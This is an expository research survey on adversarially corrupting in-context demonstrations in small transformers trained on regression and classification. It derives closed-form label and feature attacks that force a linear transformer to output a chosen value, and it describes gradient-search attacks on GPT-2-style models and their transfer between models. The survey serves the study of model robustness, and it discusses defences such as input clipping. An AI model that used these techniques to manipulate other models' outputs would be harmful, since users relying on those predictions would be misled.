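# Adversarial corruption of in-context demonstrations in transformer regression and classification

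## In-context learning and the ways a prompt can be corrupted

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its input, or prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Large language models made it widely known. For instance, a user can show a model a few sentences labelled positive or negative, and the model will label the sentiment of a new sentence in the same way. Each labelled example in the prompt is a demonstration, which consists of a feature vector x and a label y. The query is the final, unlabelled input, whose label the model has to predict. Because the prediction depends on the demonstrations, anyone who can write or alter some of them can influence it. The extent of this influence depends on the model, the length of the prompt and what the adversary may change.

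In-context learning is hard to study theoretically in language models because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks they were trained on, and the correct answer to a prompt is often debatable. Researchers therefore train small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch on simple numerical problems with exact, known answers. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, credit Shivam Garg and colleagues with starting this line of work in 2022. Garg's group trained transformers on random linear regression problems and found that the models' predictions came very close to those of ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a linear function to data.

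### Linear regression inside a prompt

Each training prompt poses a new regression problem, defined by a weight vector w with d independent standard normal entries. The N feature vectors and the query come from a Gaussian distribution, and each label is y = w·x, without noise. The model receives the feature vectors with their labels, along with the unlabelled query, and must predict w·x for the query. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model can do well over many prompts only by recovering information about w from the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses d = 20 and N = 40, so a clean prompt has twice as many equations as unknowns, and a perfect solver would make no error.

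The prompt enters the model as a matrix with d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns:

$$E=\begin{bmatrix} X & x_{\text{query}}\\ Y & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

Here X is the d × N block whose columns are the demonstrations' feature vectors, and Y is the row of their labels, so each x is directly above its own y. Each column of E is a token, one position in the sequence that the transformer processes. The zero is a placeholder for the missing label.

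An ordinary attention layer compares the columns with one another, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one (with a function called softmax), and adds to each column a weighted mixture of them all. Most of the theory drops the softmax. What remains is linear self-attention, and a transformer made of such layers is a linear transformer. In the single-layer form that Zhang and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues analyse, the layer computes

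$$f(E)=E+W^{PV}E\cdot\frac{E^{\top}W^{KQ}E}{N}$$

Training adjusts two matrices: $W^{KQ}$, which determines how the columns are compared with each other, and $W^{PV}$, which determines what each column contributes to the others. The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of the output, where the input had a zero. The name "linear" is a little misleading, since the second term is cubic in E.

Anwar and colleagues also attack transformers that use the architecture of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, including its softmax. For these models, they put x and y in separate columns, so each demonstration takes up two tokens. Their "k-token attack" changes up to k demonstrations in either layout.

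### Why the trained layer behaves like one step of gradient descent

After training, most entries of the two matrices are zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the only ones left are the bottom-right entry of $W^{PV}$, which picks the labels out of E, and the top-left d × d block of $W^{KQ}$, which compares each demonstration's features with the query's. Multiplying everything out for a test prompt with M demonstrations (M need not equal the training length N, and the layer then divides by M) gives

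$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^{\top}W\,x_{\text{query}}$$

where W is the d × d matrix that combines the two surviving pieces. The query's own column drops out because its label slot holds a zero. The prediction is an average of the labels, each multiplied by a measure of how well that demonstration's features line up with the query's.

The same expression comes out of a much older procedure. Suppose someone fits a linear function v·x to the demonstrations by gradient descent, that is, by moving v in small steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error is

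$$L(v)=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(v\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

At the starting point v = 0, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{M}\sum y_i x_i$. One step of size η therefore moves v to $\frac{\eta}{M}\sum y_i x_i$, and the fitted function predicts $\frac{\eta}{M}\sum y_i x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}$ at the query. This is the trained layer's formula with W = ηI, where I is the identity matrix. If a general matrix replaces η, the step is longer in some directions than in others, and the procedure is called preconditioned gradient descent.

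In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed weights that make one linear self-attention layer reproduce one step of gradient descent, then trained layers from scratch for comparison. The trained layer and the gradient step gave nearly the same predictions over 10,000 new tasks. After a simple rescaling, the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either set alone.

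This left open whether other weights might do better. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one linear layer, the weights with the lowest possible training loss implement a gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves the corresponding result for the preconditioned version. Training might still fail to find the best weights, because the loss is not convex and a descent method might get stuck. Zhang and colleagues show that, with an unlimited supply of training tasks and a suitable random start, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) reaches the global minimum.

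They also say what W is. For features with covariance Λ,

$$W=\left(\Lambda+\tfrac{1}{N}\Lambda+\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I\right)^{-1}$$

and for standard Gaussian features, where Λ = I and the trace is d, this reduces to

$$W=\frac{N}{N+d+1}\,I$$

The factor is below one because the matrix $S=\frac{1}{N}\sum x_i x_i^{\top}$ fluctuates around the identity. With W = cI, the prediction on a clean prompt of length N is $c\,x_{\text{query}}^{\top}Sw$, and its squared error, averaged over w and the query, is $c^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(S^2)-2cd+d$. If S were exactly the identity, c = 1 would give zero error. The fluctuations raise $\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(S^2)$ from d to d(N + d + 1)/N, which lowers the best c to N/(N + d + 1). With d = 20 and N = 40, the best c is 40/61, or about 0.66. Even on clean data, one gradient step then leaves an average squared error of d(d + 1)/(N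 + d + 1), about 6.9, compared with 20 for a model that always answers zero and 0 for least squares.

The account is exact for a single linear layer and less accurate for more complex models. von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks of linear layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and that gradient descent with a curvature correction described them better. Softmax layers also resembled the construction, but less closely. For GPT-2-style models, the formula is at best a hypothesis, which attacks can help test.

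An adversary can exploit the sum in the formula. Each demonstration adds a term that can be arbitrarily large, and the computation never checks whether that term is consistent with the others. Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing one demonstration can therefore make a linear transformer output any number.

An ordinary distribution shift changes where the tasks, features or queries come from, and researchers average the error over fresh samples drawn independently of the model. Zhang and colleagues find that the trained layer tolerates noisy labels and new query distributions under this kind of test, but not a new feature distribution. An adversary instead chooses the change to suit the particular query, and often the particular weights, so researchers ask how much error the worst permitted change can cause. Label errors that would cancel out if they were random may not cancel when an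 adversary picks them.

### Four adversaries

Papers differ widely in which corruptions they permit. Anwar and colleagues let the adversary replace demonstrations outright. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, let the adversary append demonstrations and shift their features slightly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, allow only demonstrations with correct labels. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, lets the adversary perturb only the query.

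All four use nearly the same prompt matrix and study linear transformers, so readers can easily apply a result from one setting to another where it does not hold. The terminology is also confusing, because Kumano calls the attack of Anwar and colleagues context hijacking, a name that Li and colleagues reserve for demonstrations that are correct but misleading. In the narrower usage, a hijacking attack changes demonstrations so that the model outputs a value the adversary chooses, whereas context hijacking changes a prediction using only true statements.

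| Threat model | What the adversary controls | What the adversary knows | What the adversary wants | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement without a size limit (hijacking attack) | Features, labels or both in up to k demonstrations, at any value | The model's weights, the prompt and the query | A chosen output | Anwar and colleagues |
| Appended demonstrations with bounded perturbations (adversarial suffix) | The features of M extra demonstrations, each within a distance ε of a clean draw | The model's weights, the prompt, the query and its correct answer | Any error, as large as possible | Fu and colleagues |
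| Correct but misleading demonstrations (context hijacking) | The test prompt's demonstrations: N copies of one example at the decision boundary | The query, its label and the true weight vector, but not the model's weights | The wrong one of two labels | Li and colleagues |
| Perturbed query, clean demonstrations | The query's features, within a distance ε√d | The model's weights, the demonstrations and the query's label | Any misclassification | Kumano |

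The entries on knowledge for the bounded suffix and the perturbed query follow from the papers' mathematical definitions of the attack. Both define it as the worst perturbation for a given model, prompt and query, which only an adversary with full information could be sure of finding.

Hijacking attacks come in three forms. A label attack changes only y in the chosen demonstrations, a feature attack changes only x, and a joint attack changes both. The attacker can change these values by any amount, which makes the theorems simpler but is also the main objection to this attack model. Fu and colleagues point out that a language model's prompt consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker cannot insert an arbitrary real vector.

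Fu and colleagues' own adversary takes M additional demonstrations with the same distribution as the N originals and moves each feature vector by some δ of length at most ε. It leaves the original demonstrations intact. The labels of the additional demonstrations don't change, so each is mislabelled by w·δ, which is at most ε times the length of w. Fu and colleagues intend this as a model of jailbreak suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that a language model complies. The model fits only loosely, because although the radius captures the limited effect of each token, an attacker can use any token in the vocabulary and need not stay close to a harmless one.

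Li and colleagues study classification, where the label is +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. Their adversary projects the query onto the decision boundary (the set of points where w·x = 0) and gives the projected point the label opposite to the query's. Neither label is correct on the boundary itself, so Li and colleagues treat the point as the limit of points just across it, where the opposite label is correct. The test prompt contains only copies of this example, so the model has no ordinary demonstrations to counter the misleading ones. However, the training tasks share an average direction, and a model that has stored this direction can often classify the query without any demonstrations.

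When the adversary perturbs the query, the demonstrations stay clean, and the model has to learn from them a classifier that still works on the perturbed query. Kumano proves guarantees for adversarially pretrained models in this setting. The proofs assume clean demonstrations, so the guarantees do not cover the other three adversaries.

### Measuring the damage

For hijacking attacks, Anwar and colleagues compute two mean squared distances over B attacked prompts. Here ŷ is the prediction under attack, $y_{\text{clean}}$ the correct answer and $y_{\text{bad}}$ the adversary's target:

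$$\text{ground-truth error}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat y_b-y_{\text{clean},b})^2$$

$$\text{targeted attack error}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat y_b-y_{\text{bad},b})^2$$

A high ground-truth error is bad for the model's user, while a high targeted attack error is bad for the adversary. Both can be high at once. If the correct answer is 2, the adversary's target is −5 and the model outputs 9, the squared ground-truth error is 49 and the squared targeted attack error is 196, so the attack has made the prediction wrong without bringing it close to the target.

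In their adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues take the target from a second weight vector, drawn independently from the same distribution as the true one. If the attack failed completely and the model predicted perfectly, the ground-truth error would be 0 and the targeted attack error would average 2d, which is 40 for d = 20.

When the adversary has no target, the damage is measured by how far the prediction is from the truth. Fu and colleagues take half the squared error under the worst permitted suffix and average it over tasks. Li and colleagues use the probability that the prediction has the wrong sign. Kumano uses the robust error, which counts a query as misclassified if any shift within the threat model's radius produces the wrong label. Because a large enough shift defeats every classifier, Kumano compares this error with the robust Bayes error, the lowest robust error that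 any classifier could reach, even one that knows the task distribution. The analysis also keeps the radius below the length of the mean vector that separates the two classes, since a larger shift could cancel the difference between them.

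## How one corrupted demonstration forces any prediction from a linear transformer

One extreme value can drag an average anywhere, and a trained linear attention layer predicts with an average. Anwar and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about hijacking attacks. Suppose gradient flow trains the layer on random linear regression tasks with standard Gaussian features, from a particular kind of starting point. Take a prompt with M demonstrations, a query drawn from the same Gaussian distribution and any target number $y_{\text{bad}}$. Then, with probability one, an adversary can replace any single demonstration with a pair $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ that makes the layer output exactly $y_{\text{bad}}$. The adversary can do this in two ways:

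- draw $x_{\text{adv}}$ from the same distribution as the other features, then compute a label to go with it
- pick any nonzero label $y_{\text{adv}}$, then compute a feature vector to go with it

The theorem holds at every moment of training, from the first instant to the infinite-time limit.

### What the starting point contributes

The condition on the starting point keeps the formula for the prediction simple. In a linear attention layer with arbitrary weights, the replaced demonstration would contribute four terms to the prediction, one of which contains $y_{\text{adv}}^2$. For a fixed $x_{\text{adv}}$, the prediction would then be quadratic in the label, so an adversary who could change only the label could not produce targets beyond the quadratic's maximum or minimum.

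Zhang and colleagues avoid the extra terms by starting from

$$W^{PV}(0)=\sigma\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^{KQ}(0)=\sigma\begin{bmatrix}\Theta\Theta^{\top}&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

where σ sets the overall size of the weights and Θ is a d × d matrix, scaled so that the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ sum to one. The blocks that start at zero and could affect the prediction stay at zero. Every term in their gradient either contains one of these blocks as a factor or contains an odd number of factors of the task vector w. Because w and −w are equally likely, the odd terms average out.

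The theorem also requires the matrix W in the prediction formula to be nonzero throughout training. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that, if σ is small enough, the layer starts with a lower loss than it would have with W = 0. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so W never becomes zero. For d = 20 and N = 40, their condition allows any σ below about 0.54.

Real training uses a finite number of steps and tasks, so Anwar and colleagues also tested the attack on linear transformers they had trained with stochastic gradient descent for two million steps on batches of 1,024 prompts. They computed the adversarial demonstrations from the formula for the infinite-time limit. The targeted attack error, averaged over 1,000 prompts and three random seeds, was close to zero for every kind of target they tried. The adversary therefore doesn't need to read the model's weights, because the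 limiting W depends only on the training prompt length and the distribution of the features.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained linear layer and a step of gradient descent had the same loss even on inputs that differed from those in training. This suggests that a formula derived from typical prompts may still hold for an adversarial demonstration, which usually lies far outside the training data.

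### Solving for the label and for the feature

Let the replaced demonstration be number 1. The choice makes no difference, because the layer ignores the order of the demonstrations. The prediction splits into the adversary's term and the rest:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\,y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}}^{\top}W x_{\text{query}}+r,\qquad r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^{\top}W x_{\text{query}}$$

The adversary can calculate r but cannot change it. Setting ŷ equal to the target and multiplying by M gives

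$$y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}}^{\top}W x_{\text{query}}=M\,(y_{\text{bad}}-r)$$

Everything on the right is now a known number. To find the label, the adversary fixes $x_{\text{adv}}$ and divides:

$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}}-r)}{x_{\text{adv}}^{\top}W x_{\text{query}}}$$

This fails only if the denominator is zero, which has probability zero for a randomly drawn feature vector. The demonstration's original features work as well as a fresh draw, so the adversary can leave them unchanged and corrupt only the label.

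To find the feature vector, the adversary fixes the label instead. There is one equation for d unknown entries, so many vectors solve it. The shortest one points along $W x_{\text{query}}$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}}-r)}{y_{\text{adv}}\,\lVert W x_{\text{query}}\rVert^{2}}\;W x_{\text{query}}$$

After full training on standard Gaussian features, W is a multiple of the identity, so this adversarial feature vector is a scalar multiple of the query, possibly a negative one. The formula requires $W x_{\text{query}}$ to be nonzero. If W is nonzero, this holds with probability one for a Gaussian query, because W maps only a lower-dimensional set of vectors to zero.

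The adversary can therefore make either x or y look ordinary, but generally not both, because their combined contribution has to reach $M(y_{\text{bad}}-r)$. For d = 20 and M = N = 40, an ordinary feature vector has a length of roughly 4.5, an ordinary label is about the same size, and a random target is typically about 6 away from the clean prediction. If the feature vector is ordinary, the label has to be around 80. If the label is ordinary, the feature vector needs a length of only about 18, because the adversary can point it straight along the query, whereas a random vector is nearly perpendicular to it. If the adversary changes both, a length of 9 and a label of 9 are enough, each about twice the normal size. A demonstration of ordinary size can add at most about 1.5 to the prediction even when it points along the query, so it could hit only a nearby target.

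Even if the corrupted demonstration's x or y has a typical value by itself, the pair will generally violate the rule y = w·x that the other demonstrations obey.

### A prompt with four demonstrations

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Let W be the identity, let w = (2, 1) and let the query be (1, 0), so the correct answer is 2. The prompt has four demonstrations:

| Features | Label | Label × (features · query) |
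|---|---|---|
| (√2, 0) | 2.83 | 4 |
| (−√2, 0) | −2.83 | 4 |
| (0, √2) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, −√2) | −1.41 | 0 |

The last column averages to 2, so the clean prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the adversary wants a prediction of −10 and can corrupt only the first demonstration. The four terms must add up to −40. The three untouched demonstrations contribute 4, so the corrupted one must contribute −44. The adversary can keep its features at (√2, 0) and change the label to −44/√2, or about −31.1, or keep the label at 2.83 and change the features to about (−15.6, 0).

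Anwar and colleagues sometimes describe the attack as adding a demonstration, but their formal statement replaces one. Adding also works, though it requires a slightly more extreme label. With a fifth demonstration at (√2, 0), the total must be −50. The original four contribute 8, so the fifth must contribute −58, which requires a label of about −41.0.

The third and fourth demonstrations are examples of the probability-zero exception. Their features are perpendicular to the query, so changing their labels doesn't affect this prediction. An attacker can still use either one in a feature attack. For example, moving the third one's features to about (−33.9, 0) while keeping its label at 1.41 also produces a prediction of −10.

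The layer implicitly fits a linear function whose weight vector is the average of each demonstration's label times its features. This vector is (2, 1) on the clean prompt, and either attack on the first demonstration changes it to (−10, 1). The prediction for a different query, (0, 1), is still correct, but the prediction for (1, 1) falls from 3 to −9. An adversary who didn't know the query could therefore cause large errors but could not be sure of producing a chosen value.

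### Longer prompts dilute a demonstration of limited size

If every demonstration is duplicated, the prompt has eight and the clean prediction is still 2. To get −10, the terms must add up to −80. The seven untouched demonstrations contribute 12, so the corrupted one must contribute −92, which requires a label of about −65.1. This is slightly more than twice the earlier value because the prompt now contains an intact copy of the corrupted demonstration, and the adversary must also offset its term of 4.

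The next table repeats the calculation with more copies of the same four demonstrations. The last column shows the lowest prediction the adversary can force by changing the label of one demonstration at (√2, 0), if no label can go below −10.

| Demonstrations (M) | Label needed to force −10 | First feature coordinate needed to force −10 | Lowest prediction with labels capped at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
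| 4 | −31.1 | −15.6 | −2.54 |
| 8 | −65.1 | −32.5 | −0.27 |
| 40 | −337 | −168 | 1.55 |
| 400 | −3,391 | −1,696 | 1.95 |

The required value grows almost exactly in proportion to the length of the prompt, so a limit on the values also limits the damage. Suppose every feature vector has length at most R and every label has size at most B. One demonstration's term is then at most $BR\lVert Wx_{\text{query}}\rVert/M$, and replacing it can change the prediction by no more than

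$$\frac{2BR\,\lVert W x_{\text{query}}\rVert}{M}$$

W is fixed after training, so the influence of one demonstration shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Without the limits B and R, there is no such guarantee at any prompt length.

A similar bound exists for transformers with softmax attention. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, compare two prompts that differ in a single demonstration. They assume that all inputs and labels have length at most one and that the weights are bounded, with a constant Γ limiting how sharply attention can favour one token over another. For a transformer with D layers and a prompt of m − 1 demonstrations and a query, they prove that the two outputs differ by at most

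$$\frac{2}{2m-1}\left((1+\Gamma)e^{\Gamma}\right)^{D}$$

The bound falls roughly as 1/m, like the one for the linear layer, but its constant grows exponentially with depth. With Γ = 1 and 12 layers, the constant is about 670 million, so the bound would be useful only for prompts with hundreds of millions of demonstrations. Li, Ildiz and colleagues argue that this growth is tolerable because typical transformers are not very deep (12 to 48 layers for GPT-2 and BERT), but that seems too optimistic. Their experiments are more informative, and show that a GPT-2-style model's predictions became more stable as the prompt grew longer.

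### Why the layer cannot discard an outlier

Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the algorithm the layer learns, a gradient step that adds up the demonstrations and cannot identify or remove an outlier.

The derivation works for every nonzero W, so the theorem applies even before training, when W is the matrix in the starting weights, and better training of the surviving weights cannot remove the weakness. Nonzero values in the other blocks wouldn't remove it either. The output of a linear attention layer, or of a stack of them, is a polynomial in the entries of each demonstration, and a polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit. If its entries can be arbitrarily large, a corrupted demonstration can therefore push a linear transformer's prediction arbitrarily far, unless the prediction ignores that demonstration altogether.

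A model needs an operation besides linear attention to limit an outlier's influence. For example, *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) finds that in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, a nonlinear gating layer after the linear attention learns to suppress corrupted examples.

### Ordinary least squares shares the weakness to bad labels

Least squares fits the clean demonstrations exactly, which might suggest that it is also harder to mislead. Its prediction is

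$$\hat y_{\text{OLS}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}h_i\,y_i,\qquad h_i=x_{\text{query}}^{\top}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M}x_jx_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}x_i$$

The weights $h_i$ depend on the features and the query but not on the labels, so the prediction is linear in the labels. Changing one label by δ changes the prediction by $h_i\delta$, and the adversary can reach any target with

$$y_{\text{adv}}=y_i+\frac{y_{\text{bad}}-\hat y_{\text{OLS}}}{h_i}$$

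provided $h_i$ is not zero. In the example with four demonstrations, the matrix in brackets is 4I, so least squares gives each label the same weight as the linear layer does. The label −31.1 forces −10 from both.

Although least squares does better on clean data, it can be more sensitive to a corrupted label than the trained linear layer. With standard Gaussian features, d = 20 and M = 40, the least-squares weight $h_i$ on a label typically has size about 0.16, compared with about 0.07 for the trained linear layer. The same error in one label therefore moves the least-squares prediction more than twice as far.

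Feature attacks are different because the features also enter through the inverse matrix. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of this matrix by multiplying every demonstration's features by a constant c, with labels that follow the same rule. The linear layer's prediction is then off by a factor of about c², while least squares still gives the right answer because it adjusts for the size of the features.

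That adjustment also limits the effect of corrupting a single feature vector. If the adversary in the example keeps the first demonstration's label at 2.83 and moves its features anywhere in the plane, the least-squares prediction can only range from about −0.58 to 2.58, so the adversary cannot force it to −10. The second half of the theorem, in which the adversary chooses the features, therefore fails for least squares. With 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, the range is much wider, roughly 15 in either direction, which is enough to reach most targets of ordinary size.

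Anwar and colleagues also attacked least squares by gradient search, and found that changing one feature vector worked much better than changing one label. The formula above guarantees that a successful label exists, so the search probably stopped before reaching it. They took 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. For a label with a weight of 0.16, plain gradient descent on the squared error would close only about 40% of the gap to the target in that many steps. Anwar and colleagues state that their comparison holds for a fixed computing budget.

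### Are unlimited values realistic?

The corrupted values in these examples are easy to spot. A simple range check would catch a label of −31.1 among labels between −2.83 and 2.83, and longer prompts require even more extreme labels. An attacker is even more constrained in text, because every token comes from a finite vocabulary. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that one bad example could control a language model's answer.

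The attack is more relevant to models that take numbers directly. Anwar and colleagues say people are starting to use in-context learning for tabular data, clinical decisions and robot control. An adversary who can alter a stored measurement might be able to enter a very large number. Even in these models, clipping the inputs to a fixed range would restore the 1/M limit with little downside.

The theorem's restriction to linear attention is somewhat less limiting than it used to be, because linear attention is becoming more common in real-world models, as *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) observes. But these models surround it with nonlinear components, and the theorem covers only a single linear layer on its own. Adversarial demonstrations from the theorem's formulas also fail to steer GPT-2-style models to the chosen target, although they increase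 the error.

Capping the values does not remove the problem if the adversary can corrupt several demonstrations, because their effects add up. With d = 20 and M = 40, each demonstration with a label and feature vector of ordinary size can move the prediction by up to about 1.5 if the feature vector points along the query. The typical distance to a random target is 6, so four such demonstrations, a tenth of the prompt, could cover it.

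## Attacks found by gradient search on GPT-2-style transformers

A GPT-2-style transformer has softmax attention, normalisation steps and ordinary neural-network layers, so an adversary has no simple formula for the label or feature vector that would produce a target prediction. An adversary with the model's weights can instead search for one by calculating how a small change to a demonstration would move the prediction, making the change that brings the prediction closer to the target, and repeating. Anwar and colleagues attacked their GPT-2-style models this way and found that corrupting the features of one demonstration was usually enough to control the prediction.

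### The search procedure

Their standard model has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and about 6.4 million parameters. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts, or 32 million regression problems. Training began with five-dimensional problems and added a dimension every 5,000 steps until it reached 20. The model predicts every label in the prompt from the pairs before it, so one prompt of 40 demonstrations also trains it on every shorter length.

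To attack a prompt, Anwar and colleagues pick k demonstrations at random and set the values under attack to zero. They then run gradient descent on those values while the model's weights stay fixed. If z stands for the values under attack, each step is

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big(\hat y(z)-y_{\text{bad}}\big)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. A feature attack on k demonstrations adjusts 20k numbers, and a label attack adjusts only k. Each attack runs for 100 steps, with η = 1 for features and η = 100 for labels. Anwar and colleagues chose the rates that worked best within 100 steps, and found that adding momentum made little difference.

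On a single linear layer, this procedure would find the same feature attack that the formula gives. The gradient with respect to the features always points along $Wx_{\text{query}}$, so a search that starts from zero stays on that line and ends at the shortest feature vector that reaches the target. The linear layer also shows why labels need a larger learning rate. Raising a label by one unit typically moves the layer's prediction by only about 0.07, compared with about 0.33 for moving a feature vector one unit along the query.

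The target lies between the correct answer and the answer to a different problem:

$$y_{\text{bad}}=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot x_{\text{query}}+\alpha\,w_{\perp}\cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

Here $w_{\perp}$ is a weight vector orthogonal to the true one, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the target is the correct answer, and at α = 1 it is unrelated to the correct answer. If the two weight vectors have similar lengths, the squared distance between the target and the correct answer averages about 40α². An attack that had no effect on an accurate model would therefore have a targeted attack error of about 40 at α = 1, 10 at α = 0.5 and 0.4 at α = 0.1. Even at α = 1, the target is of ordinary size and is wrong only because it disagrees with the other demonstrations.

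### One feature vector is usually enough, but one label is not

Anwar and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 prompts for each of three models that differed only in their random seeds. At α = 1, changing the features of one demonstration brought the targeted attack error close to zero. Label attacks generally had to change several demonstrations to reach a low error, whereas changing a single label is enough for a linear transformer. Joint attacks were similar to feature attacks but slightly more effective, especially when they changed only one demonstration. The results at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 followed the same pattern, and deeper models were not consistently harder to attack.

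The feature result is strong evidence of a weakness because the error is an average of squares, which can be close to zero only if the search hit the target on nearly every prompt. But the error doesn't measure how extreme the corrupted features had to be, and a simple range check might catch some of them.

The label result is harder to interpret. An average squared error of 4, for example, could mean either that every prediction missed the target by 2 or that the attack worked perfectly on 90% of prompts and did nothing on the rest. In the second case, the average would make the model look much safer than it is.

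### Why a failed search does not establish robustness

Anyone can check a corrupted prompt that gradient search finds, but a working attack may still exist when the search finds none.

A failed search for an attack can be misleading. In least squares, corrupting a single label can almost always force any prediction, yet Anwar and colleagues' search had much less success with one label than with one feature vector. The same kind of search gave the same ranking for transformers, so that ranking may partly reflect the search.

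The step size could easily have this effect. Suppose the prediction moves by s for each unit of change in a label. Each step then multiplies the remaining distance to the target by 1 − 2ηs². With η = 100 and 100 steps, the search closes about 39% of the gap if s is 0.005 and 87% if s is 0.01. It closes essentially all of the gap if s is 0.05. If s is above 0.1, each step overshoots by more than the previous error and the search diverges. Least squares typically has s around 0.16 in this setting, so the learning rate used on the transformers would fail on about half of all single-label attacks against it, even though an exact solution exists. (These figures apply to a loss computed one prompt at a time. Averaging the loss over a batch would make the effective steps smaller.)

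An attacker also has more freedom when changing features than when changing labels. A feature vector can be turned to line up with the query, but a label is one number, and its influence depends on features that a label attack cannot change. A search with limited steps should therefore find feature attacks more easily, even in a model that is vulnerable to both.

The transformers may still have some real resistance to extreme labels. The single-label attack on least squares works because the prediction changes in proportion to the label, however large the label gets. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found that trained transformers don't behave this way far outside their training range. They trained a 12-layer model on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then made the test labels ten times larger without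 changing the features. This should raise the mean squared error of any method that is linear in the labels a hundredfold, but the transformer's error rose by a factor of about 10⁸.

This makes it plausible that a transformer's response levels off or becomes erratic as one label grows, in which case some targets might be unreachable. But Liu and colleagues scaled all the labels together, and a model may treat one outlier among 40 ordinary labels differently. Because a single label is one number, a researcher could test this without gradients by sweeping the label across a wide range and recording the prediction at each value.

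### What transfer can reveal about an algorithm

Attacks can also help test which algorithm a model runs. Two models that compute the same function give the same answer to every prompt, including corrupted ones. If a prompt built to make one model predict −5 makes another predict 3, they compute different functions.

Clean prompts are much less useful for this comparison because each has only one correct answer, which every accurate method gives. Training does not determine what a model should do with a contradictory prompt, and methods that agree on clean prompts can differ widely on contradictory ones.

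However, poor transfer shows only that two models compute different functions, not whether they use different algorithms. A gradient search can exploit anything that changes the source model's prediction, including small errors peculiar to that model. Suppose two transformers both approximate least squares but make different errors far from their training data. An attack that exploits one model's errors would fail on the other, even though both could reasonably be said to run least squares on ordinary prompts.

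### Formulas for the linear layer miss the target

Anwar and colleagues first tested GPT-2-style models of several depths on corrupted demonstrations computed with the formulas for a single linear layer. The models' predictions became much less accurate but did not come close to the attack's target. A model that took one gradient step, as the linear layer does, would have predicted the target, so they conclude that the GPT-2-style models do not implement one step of gradient descent.

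That conclusion is sound, but results on clean prompts already supported it. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg et al. compared their trained transformers with least squares and with a simpler method that estimates w by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. This is one gradient step, and with 40 demonstrations no single step of this kind can come as close to least squares as the transformers did.

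The experiment can't rule out that the GPT-2-style models implement least squares, which would usually miss these targets too. In the earlier example with four demonstrations, the correct answer is 2, and the feature attack that makes the linear layer predict −10 makes least squares predict about −0.16. That prediction is wrong but far from the target, as the GPT-2-style models' predictions were. With random features, least squares would generally also miss the target of a label attack, because it weights the labels differently from the linear layer.

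### Attacks transfer between small transformers but not larger ones

Anwar and colleagues built prompts by gradient search on one GPT-2-style model and measured the targeted attack error on another. The feature attacks altered three demonstrations, and the label attacks altered seven.

Attacks transferred well between models with the same architecture but different random seeds at 3 and 6 layers, and progressively worse as the models grew. Attacks also transferred reasonably well among small and medium models of different depths, but poorly between the largest models and models of every other size. The trend with size is not perfectly smooth, because a 16-layer model consistently behaved unlike the rest, and the 12-layer and 2-layer models sometimes did as well. The 16-layer model is large only relative to the others in this comparison, with 12.7 million parameters.

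Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers might learn different in-context algorithms from different seeds, even with the same architecture and training data. A more modest explanation is that larger models have more freedom in how they behave on prompts unlike anything in training, so two of them could share a method and still react differently to the same contradictory demonstration. The test is also demanding, because the second model has to produce a particular number. Anwar and colleagues point out that in image classification, attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer transfer much less often than attacks that aim for any wrong answer.

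More recent work shows that one transformer can combine several routes to the same answer. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) studies a very small transformer trained to output the least-squares estimate. In some training runs, the estimate came mainly from a calculation that uses layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network), and another mechanism improved the fit. If several solvers can produce the same estimate, different seeds could plausibly lead larger models to different solvers. But the task is far simpler than 20-dimensional regression, so the study shows only that this can happen.

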